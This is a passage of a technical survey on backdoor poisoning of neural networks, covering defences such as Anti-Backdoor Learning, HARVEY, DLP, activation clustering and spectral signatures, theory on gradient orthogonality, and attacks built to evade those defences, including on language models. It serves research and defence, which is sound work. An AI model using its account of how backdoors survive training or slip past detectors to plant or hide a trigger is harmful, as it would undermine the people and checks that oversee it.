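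The 500 images can outweigh the 4,500 because the two averages count equally, however many images each covers. The 4,500 make up about 9% of the first average, so the hidden task has a weight of about +0.09 there and −1 in the second. Simply discarding the 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%.

### Results with and without the defence

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the same nine attacks on CIFAR-10. In the attacks marked "correct", the altered images keep their original labels.

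| Attack | What the attacker adds | Poisoned loss near zero after two epochs | ASR, without and with ABL | Clean accuracy, without and with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A fixed grid | Yes | 100%, 3.0% | 85.4%, 86.1% |
| Trojan | A pattern fitted to a network | Yes | 100%, 3.8% | 82.1%, 87.5% |
| Blend | Random pixels, faintly over the whole image | Yes | 100%, 16.2% | 84.5%, 84.1% |
| Dynamic | A different pattern for each image | Yes | 100%, 18.5% | 83.9%, 85.3% |
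| CL (correct) | A grid and noise | Yes | 99.8%, 0% | 83.4%, 89.0% |
| DFST | A change of style | Yes | 99.8%, 5.3% | 82.5%, 79.8% |
| SIG (correct) | A wave pattern | No | 99.5%, 0.1% | 84.2%, 88.3% |
| FC (correct) | An optimised change | No | 88.5%, 0.1% | 83.3%, 82.4% |
| LBA | An optimised pattern | No | 99.1%, 0.1% | 81.4%, 80.5% |

ABL did worst against a tenth attack, by Lin and colleagues, which uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger and still worked 29.8% of the time. The gains in clean accuracy may not all come from removing the backdoor, because ABL's middle 60 epochs used random cropping, flipping and masking of images, which usually improve accuracy, while the attacks were run without them.

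The defence still worked when half of the training set was poisoned, even though it isolated only 1% of the data. The ASR fell from 100% to 5.0% for BadNets, 16.1% for Trojan, 27.3% for Blend and 25.7% for Dynamic. Clean accuracy was between 61% and 71%, about two to five points lower than without the defence. When 70% of the training set was poisoned, Blend and Dynamic succeeded more than 60% of the time despite the defence.

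### Later defences that use the same difference

A rule that is easy to learn should also need fewer layers. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attached a second output head to the early layers of a network. This head trains on all the data for two epochs, then flags the 20% of examples whose losses have dropped most sharply. From then on it trains on the flagged examples, while the main head trains on the rest plus the most suspicious 1%, relabeled using the main head's own predictions. The defender discards the second head after training. Across the nine attacks tested on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 5.8%, compared with 8.6% for ABL.

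*DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2023) splits training into three stages. After ten ordinary epochs, the network has learned the hidden task thoroughly and the clean task only partly. DLP then ranks examples by the entropy of the network's prediction, which is low when the network is confident. It treats the 1% with the lowest entropy as poisoned and performs gradient ascent on them. Finally, it keeps the labels of a small set of high-entropy images, removes all other labels, and continues training with a method that can learn from unlabelled images. Any poisoned images that remain can no longer train the network to connect the trigger with the target label.

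With the BadNets trigger, the model had 75.5% clean accuracy and a 99.96% attack success rate after DLP's first stage. After the unlearning, clean accuracy was 61.2% and the attack success rate was 0.08%. At the end, they were 93.1% and 0.24%. When half of the data was poisoned, the final clean accuracy was 92.1% and the attack success rate was 3.7%.

**HARVEY.** Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, make the hidden task the first thing to learn well. Their method, HARVEY, builds a network that is good at the hidden task and bad at the clean one, then uses it to find the poisoned data:

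1. Train a network briefly on everything, and take the half of the examples with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new network on that half, then use gradient ascent to make it worse at the other half. Split the whole dataset again according to whether this network gives an example's label a probability above one half. Repeat with the most suspicious examples, for 20 rounds.
3. Use the network from the first round to rescue clean images that ended up among the suspects.
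4. Train the final network on the images that remain.

The rescue is necessary because a network specialised in the hidden task predicts the target label so readily that it fits most clean images of the target class as well as the poisoned ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL and three other defences against six attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY kept the ASR at or below 1.2%, and its average clean accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. ABL's average clean accuracy was 88.5%, and it left an ASR of 55.8% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. On a traffic-sign dataset, ABL left an ASR of 97.7% for Blend and 99.9% for WaNet. The comparison comes from HARVEY's developers, but they chose the best floor for ABL against each attack. They found that the best floor varied with the attack, whereas Li and colleagues had reported that 0.5 worked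 consistently.

### Strong attacks that are slow to learn

These defences depend on three claims: a strong attack must use a rule that is easy to learn, a network learns easy rules early, and a defender can isolate the examples that it learned early.

Li and colleagues argue that a strong attack needs a trigger that is easy to learn. If the trigger is hard to learn, the attack will either fail often or need more poisoned data, which makes it easier to notice. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how quickly a model's loss on triggered examples falls as the model gradually learns them, and treats that speed as a measure of how vulnerable the model is.

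The link is only a tendency, since SIG and LBA were two of the slower attacks in the table yet both had an ASR above 99%. The speed of learning also doesn't by itself predict whether ABL will work. ABL reduced the ASR of all three slow attacks to about 0.1%, and its worst results in the table were for Blend and Dynamic, whose poisoned losses had almost vanished after two epochs. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its trigger mixes with the background and looks like something that could occur in a clean image. They say the same of SIG, but ABL removed the SIG backdoor almost entirely on CIFAR-10.

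An attacker can also try to shrink the gap between the two losses. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) optimises the trigger so that the hidden task's loss follows the clean task's loss. This was meant to help the backdoor survive later training, but it would also reduce the gap that ABL relies on.

### When the clean task gets ahead

A network doesn't always learn the trigger rule first, even if the rule is simple. In the linear classifier, a trigger of strength 23 eventually reaches an ASR of 90% when 0.5% of all the data is poisoned. But the first training step moves the output on poisoned examples by +1.3, in the wrong direction, because the pull of the clean task (3.96) exceeds that of the trigger (2.65). *BackdoorBench* reports the same thing in real networks, where the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss in some BadNets runs that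 still ended with a high ASR.

Starting from a pretrained network can also change which task is learned first. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept most of a pretrained image network fixed and trained only its last few layers on traffic signs, with 20% of the target class poisoned. The network learned the BadNets examples at about the same speed as the clean ones, and the Blend examples more slowly. When they trained a whole network from scratch on poisoned data, it learned the poisoned examples first, so the pretrained features seem to have caused the change. Those features already suited the clean task, which made it easy to learn too.

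In that setting, none of the 392 images in ABL's lowest-loss 1% was poisoned, so its unlearning damaged performance on the clean task. With BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 46.7%, while the attack success rate fell only from 91.1% to 64.9%.

The same problem could arise in language models, since people usually adapt them from pretrained ones, though this evidence is from images. Pretraining a language model raises a different difficulty, because it generally uses most documents only once or a few times, so there is no early epoch after which to rank them all. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If the 250 are spread evenly through the data, the model probably completes a good part of its training before it learns the hidden task.

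### Clean examples that are easy too

Some clean examples are as easy to learn as the poisoned ones, even when the network learns the hidden task first. HARVEY catches nearly all the poisoned images partly by discarding many clean ones. With a small network and the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, half of the images it discarded were clean.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image, so that the network learns it quickly and HARVEY wrongly identifies it as the trigger. The ASR stayed at or below 2.6% for all six attacks, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced other clean images.

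Easy clean examples matter most when there is little poison. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack used 20 images out of 50,000. If ABL isolates 500 images, at least 480 must be clean, and ABL then trains the network to get those wrong. Li and colleagues tested ABL with as little as 1% poison, where it reduced the ASR to 13.4% or less. Isolating fewer examples may leave more poisoned images among those treated as clean, and Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than five there could noticeably raise the ASR. The network can also learn the trigger more slowly when there is less poison. The side branch in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* learned the hidden task more quickly and effectively as the poison rate rose from 1% to 50%.

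Perfect isolation would create another problem for a defence that learns the backdoor from the isolated examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models and an image classifier on poisoned examples. A model could fail to learn the backdoor from these alone, yet learn it reliably when they added clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger and has the target output, nothing in the data shows that the trigger matters, and the model can learn to give that output every time. HARVEY's training set becomes more heavily poisoned with each round, so it could have this problem. Keeping at least 1% of the images from every class probably helps, but HARVEY still tends to fit clean images of the target class, which looks like a mild form of the same failure.

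### Several triggers at once

All these defences were designed for one trigger and one target. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues put ten triggers into CIFAR-10 at once, each in its own 1% of the images. When all ten shared a target, the average ASR over four networks was 98.5%. With only ten images per trigger, Dynamic's ASR was still 90.3%, but that of the warping trigger WaNet was 5.4%. Triggers that differ this much in strength are probably also learned at different speeds, so the examples with the lowest losses may all carry the same few triggers. Unlearning those examples would not necessarily remove the other triggers. Li and colleagues did not test ABL on this dataset, but Ying and Wu acknowledge that DLP hardly works against attacks with several targets, because the difference in learning speed doesn't appear.

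Li and colleagues also tried a rule in which any trigger moves an image to the next class in the list, so that a triggered aeroplane becomes a car and a triggered car becomes a bird. The network can't apply this rule until it can recognise the object, so it can't learn the hidden task far ahead of the clean one. The same is true of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's trigger for adding two digits, because the network must first read the digits. The attacker must poison more data to make such a rule work, much as the argument about strong attacks predicts. With 1% of the data poisoned in total, the average ASR was 38% for the next-class rule and 83% for a single target class shared by all triggered images. With 10% poisoned, the next-class rule reached 88%.

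## Do the two tasks use different parts of the network?

A backdoor usually still works at the end of training, even when the network learns the trigger rule in the first few epochs and much of the clean task afterwards. Perhaps the two tasks depend on different weights, or on different combinations of the same weights, so that learning one doesn't disturb the other. That would also explain how some defences remove a backdoor without damaging the clean task. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to turn this idea into a theory and test it.

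### Two tasks in sequence

Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning as continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and may forget earlier ones. In their model, the network learns the hidden task first and the clean task second. In real poisoning, the poisoned and clean data are mixed, so they checked this simplification by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger in two ways. One run used the mixed data for 100 epochs, and the other used it for 10 epochs, followed by 100 epochs on clean images only. The angle in the table, defined in the next part, measures how differently the two tasks affect the weights.

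| Run | After 10 epochs: clean accuracy, ASR, angle | At the end: clean accuracy, ASR, angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data throughout | 71%, 100%, 72.4° | 94%, 100%, 78.8° |
| Only clean data after epoch 10 | 73%, 100%, 70.7° | 91%, 100%, 72.6° |

The ASR stayed at 100% through 100 epochs without triggered images, so the network didn't need continued poison to keep the backdoor. The order of the tasks is less clear than the two-stage model implies. Both runs started on mixed data, and by epoch 10 the network had already learned much of the clean task, so the second stage is only the last part of clean training. Zhang and colleagues saw the same order with another network and with German traffic signs, but all these networks were trained from scratch. The experiments on pretrained image networks showed that a network can also learn the clean task first, which reverses the model's two stages.

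### Gradients at right angles

Let $\theta_b$ be the weights at the end of the first stage and $\theta_c$ the weights at the end of the second. If the weights change only a little, a first-order expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives the new output on a triggered input $x_b$:

$$f(x_b,\theta_c) \approx f(x_b,\theta_b) + \nabla f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. Orthogonality, as Zhang and colleagues define it, means that this gradient is at right angles to the change in the weights, for every triggered training input. The dot product is then zero, which leaves

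$$f(x_b,\theta_c) = f(x_b,\theta_b)$$

In their persistence theorem, clean training doesn't change the network's output on triggered inputs, so the backdoor stays. Under the approximation, this conclusion is the same statement as the assumption of a right angle, so the theorem can explain why backdoors persist only if there is an independent reason to expect that angle.

In Peinemann and colleagues' linear classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so the clean and poisoned gradients are at right angles when the poisoned example lies in a direction that clean data don't use. Deep networks don't guarantee this, so Zhang and colleagues had to measure the angle.

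They ran a batch of 1,024 clean images and a batch of triggered ones through the network, averaged the loss gradient over each batch, and computed the angle between the two averages:

$$\text{angle} = \arccos\frac{g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{hidden}}}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|\,\|g_{\text{hidden}}\|}$$

When the two tasks' gradients are 90 degrees apart, a very small training step on one task has no effect on the other. Above 90 degrees the tasks conflict, as with the toy gradients (−2, 1) and (1, 0) from the discussion of interference, which are 153 degrees apart. Below 90 degrees, a very small step that helps one task also helps the other.

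The measured angle is between two average update directions at a single point in training, which isn't quite the quantity in the theorem. The theorem requires each triggered input's output gradient to be at a right angle to the total change in the weights during the second stage.

### A bound for ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues also have a weaker result that doesn't assume a right angle. Let $r_b$ be the average squared error on triggered inputs after the first stage, $\tilde r_b$ the same error after the second, and $\Delta(x_b)$ the change that clean training makes to the output on $x_b$. Since $(a+b)^2$ is never more than $2a^2+2b^2$,

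$$\tilde r_b \le 2r_b + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x_b)^2\right]$$

The first term is small if the network learned the hidden task well. For the second, the straight-line approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x_b)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{n_b}\,\left\|(\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_c)^{-1}\right\|^2\,\|\tilde Y_c\|^2\,\left\|\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b\right\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\Phi_c$ and $\Phi_b$ are the output gradients of the clean examples and the $n_b$ triggered examples, respectively. The factor with the inverse is large when some clean examples have nearly the same gradient, because the network may then need a big change in its weights to tell them apart. $\tilde Y_c$ lists how far the outputs are from the clean labels, so its size measures how much of the clean task is left to learn. The last factor adds up the squared dot products between every clean gradient and every triggered one, so it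 is zero if each such pair is at right angles.

For one clean and one triggered example whose gradients have the same length, the change in the triggered output, $\Delta$, is the clean example's remaining error times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If that error is 0.5, the triggered output changes by about 0.10 when the angle is 79 degrees and by about 0.37 when it is 43 degrees.

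The published proof of the bound relies on an assumption that no large network meets, but the bound doesn't depend on it. The proof inverts the matrix $\Phi_c\Phi_c^{\top}$, which has a row for every weight, so it needs at least as many clean examples as weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. In the straight-line approximation, gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the clean examples. Starting the proof from that change gives the same inequality, provided that no clean gradient is a linear combination of the others.

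A more serious difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues take a large overlap as a sign that clean training will remove the backdoor, which an upper bound can't show. The bound implies that a small overlap protects the backdoor, but when the overlap is large, clean training may or may not remove it.

The bound also squares the overlap and so loses its sign. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, give an exact formula that keeps it. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on an old and a new task, one step of size $\eta$ on the new task takes the weights from $w$ to $w'$ and changes the old loss by

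$$L_1(w')-L_1(w) = -\eta\,\nabla L_1(\tilde w)\cdot\nabla L_2(w)$$

where $\tilde w$ is some point between $w$ and $w'$. Every angle that Zhang and colleagues measured was below 90 degrees. For small enough steps the dot product is then positive, and a step on the clean task lowers the hidden loss as well. So clean training may have been helping to maintain these backdoors. This would fit the composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary objects. It had by far the smallest angle, yet its ASR went from 93% at epoch 10 to 94% at the end.

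### A straight boundary

The second property is the linearity of the network's response to the trigger. Most units in ResNet-18 output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Triggers tend to produce very large activity, which keeps the inputs to the units that respond to them positive, so those units act as a linear function. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single hyperplane (the many-dimensional version of a straight line) can capture the backdoor behaviour, and that it forms early and lasts through clean training. Their argument that it lasts depends on their observation that the units involved hardly overlap with the rest, so that claim is closer to a hypothesis than a proof.

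To measure linearity, they first found the 3% of units that contribute most on triggered images, using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its contributors. They then added random noise to the input of this sub-network and fitted a linear regression that predicts the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The score is the regression's $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, so a score of 1 means the response is perfectly linear.

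A high score shows that small changes have proportional effects, but not that one hyperplane separates triggered inputs from clean ones. Choosing the units with the strongest response also favours units well inside their linear range. Still, a high score isn't automatic, since a network without a backdoor scored 0.47.

### Fourteen attacks and twelve defences

The theory predicts when each kind of defence should work best. Pruning and unlearning methods are meant to remove the hidden task from the weights, so they should do best when the angle is large. Statistical methods look for poisoned examples that stand apart inside the network, and weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights. Both should do best when linearity is high. Trigger inversion should also benefit from high linearity, but Zhang and colleagues expected it to be less dependent on linearity than the other two.

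They tested this on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ten of the attacks and four of the defences. Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion method. Fine-pruning removes units, while NAD and SEAM retrain the network to make it forget the trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Does Neural Cleanse flag the network? | ASR left by fine-pruning, NAD and SEAM |
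|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | Yes | 1.5%, 0.9%, 1.5% |
| Lira | Faint noise from a trained generator | 72.8° | 1.00 | Yes | 60.4%, 100%, 2.0% |
| Blend | A faint pattern over the whole image | 72.6° | 1.00 | Yes | 5.9%, 2.2%, 2.0% |
| SIG | A wave pattern | 72.2° | 0.77 | No | 79.1%, 96.5%, 0.1% |
| Input-aware | A different pattern for each image | 70.7° | 0.99 | No | 1.5%, 1.2%, 3.3% |
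| WaNet | A slight warp | 65.4° | 0.82 | No | 1.9%, 1.3%, 2.0% |
| DFST | A change of style | 64.5° | 0.79 | No | 0.1%, 4.5%, 4.0% |
| Instagram | A photo filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | No | 0.6%, 2.1%, 2.3% |
| Reflection | A blended-in reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | No | 99.9%, 99.0%, 27.0% |
| Composite | A combination of ordinary objects | 43.0° | 0.68 | No | 91.3%, 93.9%, 52.4% |

Reflection and Composite defeated most of the defences. On CIFAR-10, the three detectors of backdoored networks missed both attacks. The four methods for finding poisoned images found none of Reflection's, though one of them, Spectre, found 80% of Composite's. On the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged both attacks. Every defence tried against the full set of attacks failed on at least one attack.

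Linearity predicts the success of Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, very well. Of the 13 attacks with a measured linearity score, Neural Cleanse flagged six of the seven that scored above 0.9 and none of the six that scored below. Linearity is a weaker predictor for activation clustering, a statistical method that looks for separate groups in the network's internal activity. Activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned images for six of the seven high-scoring attacks and four of the six low-scoring ones. On these figures, trigger inversion depends on linearity more than activation clustering does, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues expected.

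For weight analysis, they trained 30 poisoned and 30 clean networks per attack, then trained a classifier to distinguish poisoned from clean networks by their weights. It separated them perfectly for patches, fairly well for Blend (0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and barely for WaNet (0.62). This fits the prediction, though three attacks are a small sample.

The angle is a much poorer guide. SIG and Lira, at 72 to 73 degrees, survived fine-pruning and NAD, while Instagram, DFST and WaNet, at 62 to 65 degrees, did not. Across the 13 attacks, the rank correlation between angle and the ASR left after each defence, in the predicted direction, is 0.17 for fine-pruning and 0.26 for NAD. With so few attacks, neither differs clearly from zero. The correlation is 0.78 for SEAM, but it mostly reflects differences between attacks whose ASR SEAM had cut to under 4%.

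Which attacks survived fine-pruning also depended on the dataset. Lira's ASR after fine-pruning was 60.4% on CIFAR-10 but 0.3% on the traffic signs, while DFST's was 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 64.9% on the traffic signs.

### How close is 72 degrees to 90?

Zhang and colleagues treat an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network. In support, they cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, who report that the angle between the gradients of different tasks gets closer to 90 degrees as a network gets wider, but who don't set a threshold at 70.

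An angle of 70 degrees is far from a right angle compared with the angles between random directions, which typically differ from 90 degrees by about $1/\sqrt{p}$ radians in a space of $p$ dimensions. With a million weights, that is 0.06 degrees, and ResNet-18 has more than a million. The clean and hidden gradients therefore overlap in the attacks at 72 to 79 degrees, which have cosines between about 0.31 and 0.19. Moving the weights a short distance along the clean gradient changes the hidden loss 19% to 31% as much as moving them the same distance along the hidden gradient.

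Random directions may be too strict a standard, though, because gradients can align even when two tasks use no common features. Once a network classifies most images correctly, it can lower both losses by making all its scores more extreme, which would reduce the angle between the two gradients. In the network without a backdoor, the angle was 42 degrees, presumably between two batches of clean images. If so, gradients from a single task are already 42 degrees apart, and 79 degrees is most of the way from there to the roughly 90 degrees expected of unrelated tasks. Composite's hidden task, at 43 degrees, looks like more of the clean task.

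The angle also depends heavily on the network. The same BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 gave angles of 60, 69 and 76 degrees in networks with 4, 6 and 8 convolutional layers. Replacing the usual activation function in ResNet-18 with Softplus, a smoother one, gave 47 degrees. The ASR was 99% or 100% in all of these, and linearity was 0.99, so a backdoor evidently doesn't need an angle near 90 degrees to succeed.

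### What the straight-line approximation leaves out

The theory behind the persistence results comes from work on the neural tangent kernel, which describes extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Their gradients stay fixed, so if the gradients for two tasks are orthogonal at the start, they remain orthogonal.

The two tasks need not use different parts of an ordinary network. Mirzadeh and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can forget a task whose inputs share nothing with those of the next task, even where a linear model would forget nothing. An example needs only three weights. Let the output be $v(u_1x_1+u_2x_2)$, and suppose that the trigger appears in $x_2$, which is always 0 in clean inputs. After training on the hidden task, $v=1$, $u_1=0$ and $u_2=1$, so the triggered input (0, 1) gives the intended output of 1. The clean task then requires an output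 of 1 on the input (1, 0).

With the weights in the order $(v, u_1, u_2)$, the output gradient is (1, 0, 1) for the triggered input and (0, 1, 0) for the clean one, so the two gradients are at right angles. The straight-line theory predicts that clean training will change only $u_1$ and leave the triggered output at 1. But as soon as $u_1$ rises above zero, raising $v$ also reduces the clean error, so both grow. With very small steps, training ends at about $v=1.27$ and $u_1=0.79$, and the triggered output rises to 1.27. The corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment was in the same situation as this trigger.

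How much this matters depends on how far the weights move. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested a condition that a network must meet to behave almost linearly. A WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet-18, missed it by many orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 images. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that making a WideResNet eight times wider cut average forgetting from 37 to 29 percentage points, with five epochs of training per task. When Wenger and colleagues trained such networks fully, the weights moved a long way and extra width no longer helped.

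Zhang and colleagues start their linear approximation at the end of the first stage, when the network has partly settled. But the remaining 90 epochs raise its clean accuracy by 23 percentage points, so the weights probably still move too far for the approximation to be accurate.

### Does overlap cause defences to fail?

A correlation across different attacks can't settle this, because the attacks differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by varying six factors in how the attacker trains the network, using three triggers (a patch, Blend's pattern and WaNet's warp). Varying the poison rate between 1% and 50% made little difference. The other five factors, which make the hidden task less extreme or tie it more closely to the clean one, tended to lower one or both scores, and some defences did worse.

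The detailed results don't fit a simple causal account in which smaller angles make a backdoor harder to remove. Limiting the trigger to a single class of image brought the angles down to about 50 degrees. For the patch trigger, three pairs of classes gave angles of 50.3, 49.4 and 46.9 degrees, and fine-pruning left ASRs of 7%, 50% and 9% respectively. Almost identical angles were followed by very different ASRs, and the smallest angle didn't have the highest ASR. Keeping the network's internal activity close to that of a clean network also reduced the angles, to between 56 and 66 degrees at the strongest setting, yet fine-pruning and NAD still cut the ASR below 7% for all three triggers.

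Linearity has similar exceptions. Under the same constraint, the patch and Blend triggers had almost the same linearity (0.84 and 0.83), but Neural Cleanse flagged only the patch. Both measures probably reflect partly how distinct the hidden task is and partly many other factors. A controlled causal test would change the angle while keeping the trigger, labels and network fixed.

### Separate directions in shared weights

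Experiments from 2025 and 2026 approach the question through the weights themselves. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. They fine-tuned it on data with 3% poison, then trained the result a little further on 2,000 triggered images. The change in the weights during that extra training, $\hat\tau_t$, estimates the direction of the hidden task. They subtracted a multiple of it from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$:

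$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

They chose $\alpha$ by trying several values on a small validation set. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the method reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.96% to 0.02% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 85.6%. Across three datasets and three triggers, the networks kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. A direction computed from one dataset also removed the backdoor from networks trained on two others, including one where the same trigger led to a different label. So the direction seems to depend more on the trigger than on the target label.

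Measured by angle, WaNet had more overlap than BadNets in ResNet-18, but Abdelraheem and colleagues removed WaNet with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than BadNets on all three datasets. The networks and methods differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are another sign that the angle doesn't predict how cleanly a backdoor can be removed.

A direction can involve every weight, so a backdoor with its own direction doesn't necessarily have its own part of the network. *Backdoor Vectors* subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned CLIP model from those of a backdoored one and measures how concentrated the difference is, on a scale where values near 1 mean that a few weights account for most of it. For BadNets on CIFAR-100 the difference scored 0.33, the same as the change from ordinary fine-tuning, so by this measure the backdoor is spread as widely as an ordinary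 task. Random differences between the two training runs probably account for some of the spread. An attacker who edits weights by hand, as in Microsoft's Lazarus, can confine a backdoor to a few neurons, but ordinary training doesn't appear to do so.

Some units seem to serve both tasks. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) distinguishes backdoored neurons from "hybrid" ones and reduces the number of both to weaken the attack. In speech language models, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) finds that how a backdoor spreads depends on the component and the task.

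The two tasks can't be completely separate at the output. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) considers a change $\Delta z$ in the features that feed a linear output layer with weights $W$. If the change is at right angles to those weights, so that $\Delta z^{\top}W=0$, it leaves clean predictions alone, but only because it leaves every label's score the same, including the target label's. A trigger that produced only this kind of change would do nothing, so the hidden task must use some of the same output directions as the clean one. This may be why a defence that only separated the features failed against every attack in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. The classifier on top of the features could adapt and restore the backdoor.

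An attacker may also create overlap on purpose. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) puts a backdoor in a small module that generates prompts, or extra learned inputs, for an image network. The module raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 91.4%, and 0.27% of its weights carried both this gain and the whole attack. Disabling the shared function cut the ASR from 100% to zero but also cut clean accuracy to 2.5%. That is far below the 86.2% reached without the module, so bad prompts probably caused part of the damage. Even so, a defender can't simply remove the malicious part and keep the useful one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise plants its backdoor along a direction that is critical to the model, and argues that this should make the backdoor much harder to remove.

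An October 2026 experiment showed a limit to such overlap. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence that looks for suspicious directions in each weight matrix. The attacker knows how the defence works and adds an alignment constraint to the backdoor's training to evade it. At constraint strengths of 0.27 or less, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 93%, and the defence removed the backdoor entirely. At 0.28 or more, the backdoor failed even without the defence, with an ASR of at most 5.5%. In those models, the hidden task seems to have needed its own directions. The result covers only one defence and one way of evading it, and the module in *Exposing Functional Fusion* shows that the two tasks can overlap far more under a different design.

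## Finding poisoned examples by their internal representations

If the hidden task has its own directions inside the network, the poisoned examples may produce different activations from the clean ones. In the sticker example, the class labelled "speed limit" contains photographs of real speed limit signs and 100 photographs of stop signs with stickers. The trained network gives both groups the same label but uses different features to do so. A company that still has its training data can train on all of it, look for a second group of activations inside each class, delete the examples in any such group and train again.

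### Two clusters in one class

*Activation clustering* is the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned or not.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
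4. Split the class in two with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from the examples to their nearer centre is as small as possible.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits a clean class in two. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The first compares the sizes of the clusters, since a clean class should split roughly in half, unlike a poisoned one. The second uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two clusters are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The third trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The network should mostly predict their given labels if they are clean, but "stop" if they are stop signs labelled "speed limit".

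Only the third test was reliable. A class of warning signs in which 30% of the examples were poisoned split into groups of 29% and 71%, while a clean class of digits split into 30% and 70%. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without the poisoned examples. In the third test, the retrained network assigned 99% of the deleted poisoned signs to the classes they had come from.

With 10% of the handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the internal representations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6%. The method also found every poisoned example in a set of film reviews and in a set of traffic signs, where the attack used stop signs with a sticker. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class hardly affected the results. But the traffic-sign tests don't show how well the method works with small amounts of poison, because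 they used at least 15%. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant the backdoor with 10% or less.

### The direction that varies most

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they subtract the average representation $\hat R$ from every example's representation $R(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. This is the first step of principal component analysis, or PCA. Each example then gets the score

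$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains from scratch.

The method works when the poisoned examples themselves create the direction of greatest variation. Suppose they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class, and their average lies at a distance $|\Delta|$ from the clean average. The average of the whole class is then $\varepsilon|\Delta|$ from the clean examples' centre and $(1-\varepsilon)|\Delta|$ from the poisoned ones'. The extra variance along the shift is therefore

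$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2|\Delta|^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2|\Delta|^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)|\Delta|^2$$

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most runs, fewer than ten of them remained after filtering. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images. Like activation clustering, the method failed on raw pixels, because the poisoned images stand out only after the network has amplified the trigger.

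### A shift of 10 and a shift of 2

For example, a class might have 5,000 examples with 512 numbers in each representation, and an attacker might have poisoned 5% of them, or 250 examples. Clean representations have a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. If poisoning shifts the representations by 10 units in one direction, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along that direction. A shift of 2 units adds only 0.19.

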